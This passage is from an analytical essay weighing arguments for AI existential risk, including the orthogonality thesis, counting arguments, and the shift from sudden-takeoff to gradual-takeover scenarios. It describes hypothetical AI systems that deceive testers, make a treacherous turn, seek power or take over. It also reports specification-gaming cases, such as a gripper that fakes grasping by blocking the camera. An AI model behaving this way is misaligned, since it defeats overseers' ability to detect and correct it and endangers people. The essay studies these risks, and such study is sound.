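Some proponents say that critics object because they don't know the arguments. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism, lists "AI Risk Denialism" among his keywords, and ends by suggesting ways to reduce the doubts among AI researchers. This treats disagreement as a problem to fix, which is premature if some of the doubters have good objections.

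In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, and that the participants least worried about AI safety were also the least familiar with such concepts. Yet 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so most accepted a modest version of the worry without knowing one of the main arguments for it.

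The survey makes it more plausible that many experts dismiss the case without having encountered it. But it can't show that unfamiliarity causes the dismissal, because people who find a subject silly don't read about it, and many of those who do were already worried. The sample of 111 is also small for such a large and varied field, and people who care about safety may have been more willing to take part. Most importantly, the survey isn't evidence of whether Davis or Loosemore had done the reading. Their own texts show that they had, while Etzioni's article discusses a book at some length but misses its central argument.

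Few of these critics abandoned their position afterwards. In a video quoted by The Robot Report, Brooks repeated that "none of our AI systems have any intentionality". LeCun's essay with Zador restated the view Russell had already criticised. Loosemore softened his conclusion slightly. His 2014 abstract says that a badly designed machine would modify itself "to make itself safe". A later forum version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, says the machine would make itself less unstable and "(probably) safer".

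Etzioni changed his position the most. He remained a sceptic, but he now said what evidence would worry him. In 2020 he returned to *MIT Technology Review* with an article on how to know whether AI is about to destroy civilisation. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he listed warning signs that general AI was coming soon, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and machines that can formulate learning problems for themselves.

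## Do the arguments use one word for two different things?

An argument with true premises can still be invalid if one of its key words changes meaning. Critics say the AI risk argument does this with "intelligence", and they make related charges about "goal" and the orthogonality thesis. The charge about "intelligence" mostly fails, because the word can keep one meaning throughout the argument. The shift from "can" to "will" is more damaging. The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, but some people have used it as if it showed which minds engineers are likely to build.

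### Three readings of the orthogonality thesis

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom called intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He then restated the thesis in terms of what "could in principle" be combined, which is clearly a claim about what could exist. The wording about axes is easier to misread, since someone who knows a little statistics may take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". On that reading, knowing how intelligent a machine is would not help you predict its goals.

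People use the name for at least three claims, which support different conclusions:

| Reading | What follows from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence with terrible goals is possible | Intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals | How likely terrible goals are |
| Such a mind is no harder to build than one with good goals | Developers who want a strange goal face no special obstacle, and neither do those who want a good one | Which goals developers will aim for, and whether they will get them |
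| Such a mind is what people will probably build | Catastrophe is likely unless somebody corrects or stops the machine | Whether anybody can |

In *General purpose intelligence*, a longer defence of the orthogonality thesis, Stuart Armstrong says he will argue only that highly intelligent agents with more or less any goal are possible, not that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense". But he also writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the goals an agent could have, which many readers would take as a claim about likelihood.

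Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, adds a strong form, the claim that having an agent pursue a given goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. He imagines an alien who credibly offers humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of paperclips, although they don't care about paperclips for their own sake. The strong form applies equally to kind and cruel goals, so on its own it gives equal reason for hope and alarm. It also concerns how a mind reasons once it has a goal, so some goals may still be much harder to train into a machine than others, for instance because good examples are scarce.

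The fullest statement of the motte-and-bailey charge comes from inside effective altruism, a movement whose members have put a lot of money and many careers into AI safety. In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Sasha Cooper (2022) treats the possibility reading of the orthogonality thesis as the motte and divides the bailey into two parts. The inner bailey is the plausible claim that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI. The outer bailey is the claim that intelligence and motivation are almost independent, which would make a human-friendly superintelligence extremely unlikely. Cooper does not think Bostrom or Armstrong meant to mislead anyone.

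Cooper also tried to measure the confusion with two small polls. In one, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies no relationship, or an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility, though an early comment may have steered them. The samples are tiny and the wording clearly mattered. Cooper guesses that between 20 and 80 per cent of effective altruists who know the thesis misread it. The published examples are better evidence. A paper by David Denkenberger and colleagues cites Bostrom's essay for the statement that a superintelligence's goals are "essentially arbitrary", which an argument about possible minds can't support. Cooper also quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote that the machine's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. This example is weaker because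 MacAskill was describing a scenario that people associate with Bostrom's book.

The gap in the logic is clearer in an earlier exchange, in which the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) replied to four statements from Yudkowsky. The first three were the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and the possibility of very rapid gains in capability, and the fourth was that together these make unfriendly AI a critical problem. Caplan agreed that AIs are "not automatically nice" but called this a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature, group or species is automatically nice. He said the conclusion would follow only if the first premise were that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He found that plausible, but only because he expected many governments to build un-nice AIs on purpose.

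Caplan was right that Yudkowsky's fourth statement doesn't follow from the first three. It includes the claim that AI "by default does things we regard as harmful", which none of them establishes. The second comes closest, because it describes what a paperclip maximiser would do, but it doesn't show that anyone is likely to build one. When Caplan objected, Yudkowsky did not retreat to the weak reading. He commented under the post that only probabilities matter, and rightly asked whether Caplan thought that machines as un-nice as a paperclip maximiser were improbable unless governments made them deliberately. Caplan does not use the term "motte-and-bailey" in the post.

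Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, applies the term "motte-and-bailey" to Bostrom himself. In *Deconstructing Bostrom's classic argument for AI doom*, she introduces a long interview on the subject with the psychologist and philosopher Lance Bush. She thinks the orthogonality thesis is trivial if it is about logical possibility and false if it is about how often particular goals will accompany intelligence. *Contra Nora Belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* replies that people really used to believe that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good. On this account, the thesis looks trivial today because it persuaded people. Garfinkel also uses the thesis against that belief in his interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, to answer opinion pieces that say anything so smart would know better than to make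 paperclips.

This defence is historically fair. But if proponents meant the thesis only to remove an objection, it doesn't help estimate how likely bad goals are, and a critic who never believed in automatic benevolence can accept it and stay unworried.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom did give a reason for moving from what is possible to what is probable. He wrote that it is "technically a lot easier" to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one that values human welfare, and he concluded that, without a special effort, the first superintelligence may have some such goal. Belrose can reasonably doubt this engineering premise, since the simplest goal to write down may not be the easiest one to train into a machine. That makes the premise doubtful, but Bostrom does not equivocate in this passage.

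### Müller and Cannon on "intelligence"

Two philosophers have made the charge of equivocation in its strictest form. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument like this:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and it would be out of their control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk to humanity.

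They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, since superintelligence covers nearly all cognitive tasks. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding good ways to achieve whatever goal one has. Because the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

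Müller and Cannon then try each meaning in both premises, starting with general intelligence. Humans have this kind of intelligence, and they sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. A person who grew up wanting only to count grains of sand could come to reject that goal. A machine that surpassed humans in nearly everything should be able to do the same, so the second premise would need substantial new support.

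Now suppose the argument is about instrumental intelligence throughout. Programs already play Go better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they consider only the board. The dangerous chess machine in one of Omohundro's papers looks beyond the game and realises that more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would help it win. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to consider things outside the original task as a mark of general intelligence. They ask why a machine that can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Any line between the thoughts it can and can't have seems arbitrary to them.

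The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He says that the machine can have all of these thoughts, but that considering a proposition is different from accepting it. A superintelligent Go player can consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If its only measure of utility is games won, it will conclude that it doesn't. More intelligence won't change its mind, just as more intelligence wouldn't bring anyone closer to believing that the moon is made of green cheese.

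Häggström treats the revision of goals similarly. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would need a criterion for comparing the two goals, and its only criterion is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. A stronger AI that could read the maximiser's code might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the maximiser changed its goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. The maximiser would then give up its goal for the sake of paperclips. Since even this reasoning is a search for means to an end, Häggström concludes that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence.

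Häggström seems to be right about frames. Noticing that an opponent will take a bribe helps the machine to win, whereas deciding that winning is unimportant would replace its goal, so the line between these thoughts isn't arbitrary. But he admits that his case is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. The case would fail if moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them would compel it to act accordingly. He doubts this combination, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order, but doesn't rule it out. Even if it held, humans might not be safe. Bostrom considers whether the true morality might be to maximise pleasure, in which case a superintelligence would have moral reasons to rebuild all matter, including human brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

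The two papers also contain a small dispute over a straw man. Müller and Cannon suggest that proponents could rescue the thesis by assuming that nobody can reason about final goals, and they imagine such a proponent saying there is "no way that we can even discuss" whose ethics is better. Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man", since he is sceptical about moral truths and still argues about ethics almost daily. He is right that his scepticism doesn't commit him to thinking ethics can't be discussed. However, Müller and Cannon had offered the assumption as something a proponent could add, and complained that nobody had stated or defended it.

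Bales and colleagues reply that human beings have general intelligence, yet some have threatened large parts of humanity without the self-examination that Müller and Cannon expect. Bales and colleagues also propose avoiding the disputed word and speaking of "supercapability", meaning great skill at the various tasks useful for gaining power. Alexander recommended the same remedy for "singularity". It works fairly well here because the argument about control depends only on what the machine can do.

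Cannon also posted the paper on the forum LessWrong and asked for criticism. In the discussion, titled *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a commenter objected that most proponents believe only that a superintelligence could be out of control, while the first premise implies that it would be. One of the paper's authors answered that they had meant "definitely out of human control", and that "perhaps that is not required, so the argument has a different shape". This was a substantial concession, because the authors had presented their version as the standard argument. They said they had looked for a sound argument and had not found one, but they never claimed, in the paper or on the forum, to have shown that AI is safe.

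Another commenter offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample. It is a mathematical model of an agent that never abandons its goal and would be superintelligent if anyone had enough computing power to run it. Someone replied that AIXI cannot reason about its goals, so it can't show what a machine that did reason about them would do. The reply is correct, but the example still counts against Müller and Cannon. If a machine can plan superbly without being able to question its goal, then great capability doesn't guarantee reflection.

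If "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of real situations, including those that involve people, the first premise describes a machine that could well be dangerous, and the second is plausible unless the Tall Order holds. On this reading, no key noun changes its meaning, but the argument still establishes only the possibility claim, because "can" in the second premise means "could in principle". Similarly, most countries will have another prime minister before long, and a prime minister can have any first name, but this does not make a prime minister named Zebedee a realistic prospect.

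The missing premise is a probability. Suppose the chance that people build a superintelligence they can't control is one half. If the chance that its goals are lethal is 1 per cent, the chance of catastrophe by this route is 0.5 per cent. If the chance of lethal goals is 90 per cent, the result is 45 per cent. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with both figures. Häggström says the argument still holds because any nonzero probability counts as a risk. He adds in a note that "nonzero" tends to suggest "very small", which he doesn't mean, and that he puts the risk from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10 per cent. The two premises he defended can't produce a probability, so he has to refer readers to one of his books for his reasons.

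### Thin and thick senses of "goal"

The word "goal" causes a similar problem, since in its thinnest sense everything has one. Take any machine and write down what it would do in every situation. Now define a utility function *U* over complete histories of the world:

*U*(*h*) = 1 if every action the machine takes in history *h* matches the list, and *U*(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

Any machine is a perfect utility maximiser under a function that gives the maximum score of 1 to whatever it does. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that rewards exactly those twitches. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in 2018. Because the description fits every machine, it can't distinguish the dangerous ones. The twitching robot has no use for money, and its score doesn't fall when someone switches it off, because a machine that is off takes no wrong actions.

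In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel uses a slightly richer sense, in which a system has a goal if it is useful to explain its behaviour as an attempt to do something. A thermostat has the goal of keeping the temperature steady, and a chess program has the goal of winning. This sense excludes some machines, but it includes systems, such as thermostats, that do not resist being switched off.

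The argument for power-seeking requires a much more demanding sense of "goal". The system has to predict the outcomes of different plans, compare how well they serve the goal, and look far enough ahead for power to be worth having. Russell's coffee-fetching robot does all three. Even then, the argument depends on what the goal is. Bales and colleagues point out that resources are not much help to a system whose goal is to do nothing.

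People often move from the thin sense to the thick one by appealing to coherence. A commenter on *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* argued that an agent's final values must be expressible as a utility function, or else the agent is open to Dutch books (sets of bets that look acceptable one by one but together guarantee a loss). The commenter added that no reasoning about ethics could ever move a paperclip maximiser. The argument about bets shows at most that an outsider could describe a sensible agent as maximising something, but the claim about ethics assumes that the machine contains a fixed function that guides its actions. Another commenter in the same discussion complained about this confusion between the claim that every agent "can be seen as" maximising a utility function and the claim that the agent has one "as a component".

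Even the point about bets may be too strong. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the theorems people usually cite don't show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses. For example, an agent may lack a preference between some options without being exactly indifferent between them, and still protect itself by refusing to swap into anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

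Proponents have a better argument for thick goals, and it doesn't depend on coherence. Bales and colleagues report Joe Carlsmith's view that systems which plan towards goals will be good at complicated tasks in the real world. Developers may therefore build such systems deliberately, or training may produce them by accident. Drexler, who favours advanced systems without goals, disagrees. This is a dispute about technology that evidence could settle. But a proponent who relies on Carlsmith's prediction should say so, because "any intelligent system maximises something" sounds like a proof but doesn't support the prediction.

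### Counting possible minds

Some people argue from which goals are possible to which are probable by counting them. They reason that the range of possible goals is enormous and only a tiny part of it is compatible with human survival, so a superintelligence's goals will almost certainly fall outside that part. Cooper quotes a version from Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety. Miles asks why anyone should expect the goals to fall in the tiny part without a specific reason to think we will be sampling from it.

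In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel answers this kind of argument with an analogy to aircraft windows. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. With ten windows that can each be open or shut, only one of the 1,024 arrangements has them all shut. But it would be foolish to predict that manufacturers will sell planes with open windows. Garfinkel argues that the process that produces a thing may favour benign designs strongly enough to outweigh their rarity.

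A proponent might say that the comparison is unfair, because engineers choose where the windows go, while nobody writes a trained system's goals directly. Garfinkel has another example that avoids this objection. Most of the preferences a person could have about how the matter in a room is arranged would involve tearing everything apart and putting the pieces in particular places, because there are far more ways for things to be in pieces than intact. Hardly anyone has such preferences, even though no designer gave people their preferences.

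The chance of getting a bad design depends heavily on how designs are selected. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 of 100 possible designs are bad. If each is equally likely to be selected, the chance of a bad one is 99 per cent. Now suppose that developers test what they build, and that the good design is 1,000 times as likely to be selected as each bad one. The good design has a weight of 1,000 and the bad ones have a combined weight of 99, so the chance of a bad design is 99/1,099, or about 9 per cent. That is much lower, but it would still support the serious-chance claim.

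Selection can also favour bad designs. Suppose one of the 99 behaves perfectly in every test but would turn on people later, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Its test results match the good design's, so it also gets a weight of 1,000. The bad designs now weigh 1,098 out of 2,098, and the chance of a bad one rises to about 52 per cent. With 50 such lookalikes it would be about 98 per cent, close to the original 99. In these examples, the chance of a bad design depends mostly on how many harmful designs pass the same tests as the good one, and much less on the total number of possible designs.

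Bales and colleagues describe two small experiments in which training selected the wrong thing. In one, developers rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points without winning the race. In the other, researchers trained a system to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to collect shields, which helped against the monsters, but it kept collecting them where there were no monsters. During training, nobody could have told whether the system's goal was shields or protection. The experiments show only that training can select the wrong thing, and in the boat race the fault was obvious to anyone watching.

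The argument over counting became more heated in 2024, when Belrose and Quintin Pope published a post called *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They compared the counting argument with one about overfitting, which is when a neural network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. Of the functions that fit the training examples, far more fail on new ones than succeed, so a simple count implies that networks will be useless on anything new. In practice they often do well. A defender can sensibly answer that each possibility should be weighted by how easily training finds it. But the weights then determine the result, so anyone defending the default claim needs evidence about the weights.

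Critics of the risk case sometimes use counting arguments too. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow found mixed support for instrumental convergence. Bales and colleagues note that, in his negative results, he assumed an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. If random sampling is a poor guide to what engineers will build, that weakens his negative results as well.

More recently, the blogger segyges raised the objection against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *Counting arguments and AI* accepts the basic orthogonality thesis as roughly correct, but blames the prediction of doom on how people have defined and interpreted it. One of its comparisons is with autocorrect, which doesn't check every possible correction at each keystroke because there are far too many. This is a fair criticism of anyone who argues only from the number of possible goals. However, Yudkowsky and Soares's premise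 that a system's goals are hard to shape is a claim about the selection process, so refuting every counting argument wouldn't necessarily refute it.

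## Did the reasons for worrying about AI change between 2014 and 2020?

The reasons did change. Bostrom's argument depended on a sudden jump in capability, but by 2020 several prominent researchers were defending a similar worry that didn't depend on such a jump. Critics can reasonably ask why the worry persisted without one of its main premises. One reason is that different people were now making the case. Most of those who changed their minds said so publicly, but it was often unclear which argument the wider group of people working on AI safety was relying on.

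### What the sudden jump was for

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, worked out how much of *Superintelligence* depended on the jump. He finds three features in the book's argument: it treats the alignment problem as the source of the danger, assumes that superintelligence will probably arrive through a discontinuous jump, and concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely. The conclusion needs the jump because three of the steps towards it do:

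- A single AI system could gain a decisive advantage. To overpower everyone, it has to be far ahead of all other AI systems as well as people, and under gradual progress its rivals would be close behind.
- People could not solve the alignment problem by trial and error, since they would have few smaller failures to learn from.
- There would be a treacherous turn. Under gradual progress, people would probably catch weaker systems trying to hide their goals.

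In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom said much less about how machines would reach the human level than about what would happen afterwards. In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel says he doesn't remember anything in the book that directly compares a sudden arrival with a gradual one. In the sudden version, which he calls the "brain in the box", a breakthrough produces a single machine with a humanlike intellect in a world otherwise much like today's. In the gradual version, AI systems learn to do more tasks every year. By the time one system can do everything a person can, other systems already do most of it better, so there is no clear moment at which a takeoff from "human level" could begin.

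### Arguments without the jump

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, wrote the best-known replacement, *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He says the usual picture, in which one powerful AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, is probably wrong, and he describes two other ways to fail. In the slow one, training makes machines very good at achieving whatever people can measure, so a machine might reduce reported crime without reducing crime. As machines make more of the decisions, measurable targets crowd out what people really wanted, until nobody can put things right. In the faster one, training happens to produce systems that seek influence. They behave well as long as this helps them, and then a war or some other shock sets off a chain of failures in which people permanently lose control.

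The faster story resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, spread over many systems. The slow one has no obvious counterpart in his main argument.

Adamczewski groups Christiano with Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Both drop the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities but still see alignment as the problem. They argue that human values will eventually lose their influence unless people solve alignment before advanced AI spreads through the economy. Adamczewski thought they were agnostic about whether to call this an existential risk. A slow loss of control would fit Bostrom's broad definition if people could never reverse it, and *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) counts both "accumulative" and "decisive" risks as existential.

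In this argument, human values could fade if machines in general were far ahead of people, whereas a machine that conquers the world must be far ahead of every other machine. Gradual progress could easily put machines that far ahead of people, but it also gives people time to fix what goes wrong. A safety researcher commenting on Adamczewski's summary was not satisfied with this reassurance, because people might see that an early system was misaligned and still be unable to correct it easily, and they might keep using it because it was "aligned enough" to be useful. The researcher still expected humanity to cope, mostly out of a general faith that people can deal with problems. Another commenter imagined decades of worsening accidents, with some countries banning the research while others accelerated it in the hope that smarter systems would help.

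The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection to Christiano. A principal-agent problem arises when someone delegates a task to an agent with different interests, such as a mechanic who charges for servicing that the car doesn't need. As Garfinkel tells Lempel and colleagues, Hanson thought Christiano had just imagined such problems with much smarter agents, and said that nothing in the economic literature suggests smarter agents make them worse. This is a good reply to the claim that smarter agents are automatically worse, but it is less convincing if machines also take over the work of the courts, inspectors and competitors that keep human agents roughly honest. Christiano replied to Hanson, and the exchange then trailed off.

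Other people proposed dangers that have nothing to do with alignment: misuse of AI, war between great powers, and competition that gradually erodes what people value. Adamczewski says these don't depend on a jump either, but are rarely existential in scale. Citing them also changes the subject. If a critic argues that machines won't turn against their makers, a proponent might reply that a dictator could still use obedient ones. That may be true, but it doesn't defend the original claim, and alignment research would do little to stop the dictator.

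Adamczewski found it hard to tell which of the many available arguments actually motivated people. He sketched three attitudes among those who care most about the long-term future. Some prioritise AI because they think a jump is probable. Some have reasons that don't involve a jump. Others focus on the possibility of a jump, however unlikely, because they see no other way to affect the long-term future. A commenter pointed out that he had left out people who think a jump is unlikely but still likely enough to be worth preparing for. They hold the serious-chance claim without the default claim, so showing that a jump is improbable does not refute them.

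### Ngo's six arguments

Earlier in 2019, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo had come back from a conference surprised by how many different reasons people there gave for the same concern. Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, listed six, and said that a person could believe any one of them without believing the others:

1. Maximisers are dangerous. A superintelligence will act as if it is maximising something, nobody can write down exactly what people value, and the machine will improve too quickly for anyone to correct it.
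2. Nobody knows how to load a target into a machine. Even if people could say exactly what they wanted, they couldn't make a machine try to do it. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet humans ended up wanting many other things.
3. Ordinary AI could take over the economy. Competition punishes any company or country that slows down to align its machines, and people gradually lose the ability to correct them. (Ngo credits this argument to Christiano.)
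4. Humans aren't safe either. Nobody's values are reliable enough for absolute power over the long-term future, so a machine that faithfully followed one person's values could still end in disaster.
5. People could misuse obedient AI, or make catastrophic mistakes with it.
6. AI will have a very large impact. It could matter as much as the industrial revolution, or even make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet.

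Ngo describes the argument about maximisers as Yudkowsky and Bostrom's main thesis when they founded the field. It is also the only one of the six arguments that, as he states them, clearly depends on very rapid improvement.

More arguments for a conclusion usually make it more likely to be true, but Ngo thought their quality mattered much more than their number, since weak arguments are easy to make up. He warned that a field keeping its conclusions while its reasons change is a sign of motivated cognition (reasoning towards an answer one already wants), but he considered such a change only weak evidence that the arguments were bad.

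He also defended the field with a comparison he credits to Beth Barnes, another safety researcher. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have worried that someone would use one deliberately, that one would go off by accident, that the chain reaction would be much larger than expected, or that the weapons would destabilise politics. An anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s might have been just as divided about its reasons and would still have been right to worry.

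The nuclear comparison shows that a real danger can attract many different arguments. It is less useful for judging a change in reasons, because people could have held all four nuclear worries from the start. The movement would have looked more suspicious if everyone had joined for fear of a runaway chain reaction, heard physicists rule it out, and only then discovered the danger to politics.

Wei Dai, who had taken part in these discussions since the early days, replied that the warning was unfair to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and other early proponents, because many of the supposedly new arguments were old. He gave three examples:

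- Yudkowsky's early proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better, already took seriously the problem that humans are unsafe.
- In an even earlier scenario of Yudkowsky's, an AI would in effect replace the laws of physics with safer rules, which would have removed some of the vulnerabilities on Ngo's list.
- Early proponents wanted a single dominant power partly because some of them, including Dai, feared that competition among many AI systems would end badly whatever anyone did.

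These examples show that early proponents had thought about the problems, but not that the problems were part of the public case for AI risk. Dai himself said that perhaps people had later failed to write the arguments up clearly or emphasise them as much. His own favourite argument, for example, is that a good long-term future requires getting many hard philosophical questions right, which makes the target for AI even smaller. He had been pressing it since the early days, but it wasn't on Ngo's list, and his separate post about it, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai 2019), came out only after Ngo's, so a critic in 2014 could hardly have been expected to answer it.

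Ngo apologised and promised to rewrite the passage. His original warning was about someone whose reasons change while their conclusions stay the same, whereas the revised version is about the conclusions of "a field". The new claim is much easier to defend, because the reasons given in a field can change without anyone changing their mind. It is also a weaker accusation, since a field can't be dishonest in the way a person can.

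Ngo then listed the changes he thought he had seen over the past decade, with the warning that he was a newcomer and might be wrong. Researchers worried more about loading a target into a machine and less about recursive self-improvement. More of them expected a slow takeoff, and more took Christiano's argument seriously. Many had also come to doubt that coherence theorems show that an advanced AI will maximise something insatiably. He suggested three explanations:

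- The original arguments attracted new people, who disagreed with them and came up with their own.
- Some of the original proponents changed their minds.
- Critics had misread the original proponents, or the proponents had stressed some of their beliefs at the expense of others, so that only the emphasis changed.

There is some evidence for each of these explanations, and Ngo would have been surprised if any one of them accounted for most of the change. Garfinkel became interested in AI risk through Bostrom's book, which he later criticised. Ngo also changed his mind, though he was not one of the founders. Dai's examples suggest that the emphasis changed. Ngo thought the first two explanations would count weakly against the importance of AI safety, and he and Dai disagreed about how much.

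Another commenter suggested why the emphasis might have moved away from self-improvement. If taking over the world required 500 separate cognitive abilities, people probably couldn't build them all, so the argument depended on a machine that would build the rest. If it required only five, people could build them directly. On this account, successes in narrow AI made the premise of self-improvement unnecessary without refuting it. That is a good reason to stop mentioning the premise, but self-improvement had also explained why there would be no time to correct mistakes, and the commenter's account doesn't replace that explanation.

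Ngo later added a note saying that his views had shifted significantly. He now thought that the arguments about maximisers, target loading and ordinary AI, and the stronger version of the argument about large impacts, were facets of a single "second species" argument: people control the world largely because of their intelligence, so much more intelligent machines will probably end up in control unless someone finds a way to prevent it. He no longer considered the unreliability of human values an AI safety problem. So the apparent spread of arguments depended partly on how he had counted them. But grouping them together doesn't rule out a change in the reasons, because the argument about maximisers needed the sudden jump and the "second species" argument doesn't.

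### Garfinkel's doubts

The most thorough public reassessment was Garfinkel's interview with Lempel and colleagues in 2020. It is not independent of Adamczewski's analysis, since Adamczewski wrote that many of his ideas had originally been Garfinkel's. Adamczewski also published his essay unrevised, "despite significant flaws", because he was starting a new job. Both men worked at Bostrom's institute, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be, though neither had an obvious motive to find fault with the institute's best-known book.

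Garfinkel put the chance of a really large jump below 10 per cent, a number he called somewhat made up. Without a jump, he thought, people would see dangerous tendencies early. His example was a simulated robotic gripper that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. He thought that if training tends to produce deceptive systems, and people use millions of them, somebody will catch some of them long before any one system could destroy the world. The gripper is reasonable evidence that some failures show up early, although noticing a problem is easier than solving it. It doesn't show that all failures will show up early, because the gripper had no hidden plan to protect.

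He was also dissatisfied with the newer arguments. One of them concerned mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system with goals that differ from the ones its designers were selecting for. He found the idea plausible but tenuous, and it rested largely on one online paper from the previous year. More generally, he said he disagreed with much of what people had argued in detail, and that the ideas he found more sympathetic often consisted of "a couple of blog posts". He thought nobody would accept a case for worrying about climate change that depended on a few blog posts, some conversations and a book that many people had moved away from.

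Garfinkel compared himself to a reader who finds a doubtful assumption and some missing steps in a mathematical proof. The theorem may still be true, and the proof may be repairable, but nobody should treat the theorem as proved. His estimate of the chance of an existential accident had fallen roughly tenfold. He had become more concerned about other ways AI could affect the long-term future, but not enough to offset the drop. His remaining worry about accidents came from a very general argument that AI systems already have safety problems, future systems will probably be extremely powerful, and the danger may grow with their power.

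He still favoured work on AI safety. He would encourage a machine-learning researcher interested in the long-term future to go into alignment, but he would not tell someone already drawn to biological risks to switch. In a remark added after the recording, he said that the film *The Boss Baby* had cost more than the world had ever spent on AI safety and governance research aimed at the long term, and that the field deserved at least five times the film's budget.

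Garfinkel's conclusion changed along with his reasons, so his case doesn't fit the pattern Ngo had warned about. He lowered his estimate and no longer thought that AI clearly deserved priority over other causes. His recommendation still held because it depended only on a modest version of the serious-chance claim, given how little anyone was spending.

### Open and silent changes

Christiano rejected the old picture at the start of his essay, Garfinkel described his change of mind in an interview, and Ngo added a note to his post. None of them moved the target, since each told readers what he no longer believed. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, published by AI Impacts, lists counterarguments beside each argument. The first argument, which has no step about a sudden jump, is that people build agents, fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and make them competent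 enough to get their way.

Some readers changed their views without saying so publicly. Many people had taken up AI safety because of Bostrom's book or Yudkowsky's essays, as Garfinkel had, but few explained in public what they later thought of the jump. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that much of the reasoning was in people's heads or in private documents. Someone who noticed a gap could easily assume that an expert had dealt with it in a document they hadn't seen, and the wide acceptance of the arguments made it look as if someone had checked them. This could happen without anyone being dishonest, but it left critics without a stable text to answer. People could also go on giving money and choosing careers because of an argument that some of its best-informed readers had stopped believing.

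MIRI's researchers, by contrast, mostly continued to expect the jump, and in 2020 Garfinkel named them among the people who still did. Yudkowsky's main argument came from human evolution, which took a species from making only crude tools to reaching the moon in relatively few generations. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo replies that human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and had little time to diverge, so a major change in the underlying algorithms is unlikely and other explanations of human success are preferable. A critic can't accuse Yudkowsky of quietly dropping the premise that a jump will happen.

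The early reasons were prominent again in 2025, when MIRI restated its case in *The Problem*. It argues that AI systems can modify and improve themselves "far more rapidly and fundamentally than humans can" because so much of their architecture is digital. A commenter objected that AI systems about as good as humans at software engineering and machine-learning research might exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones, which would then arrive in a very different world. One of the people behind *The Problem* called this "a cruxy point of divergence with our closest allies", meaning that it explained much of their disagreement, and saw the objection as a reason to rewrite the text.

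The idea that AI will speed up AI research has also returned, now that developers use their own systems for part of that work, and it doesn't require a sudden jump. Garfinkel explained to Lempel and colleagues in 2020 that the supply of human researchers limits how fast technology can improve, because better technology doesn't quickly produce more people. If machines do the research, each improvement can directly speed up the next. He gave at least a one in three chance that change would eventually become radically faster. If it did, he thought there was less than a 5 per cent chance that the transition would take two years or less.

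A gradual speed-up of this kind would restore part of Bostrom's argument that had relied on the jump, because people would have less time to learn from small failures. It would not by itself put one system far ahead of all the others. Lempel suggested that a system could get that far ahead once it contributed more to AI progress than all the others combined. Garfinkel agreed that such a system might then extend its lead, but said that some large jump must already have happened for it to reach that position.

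## Did language models refute an old claim, or was it never made?

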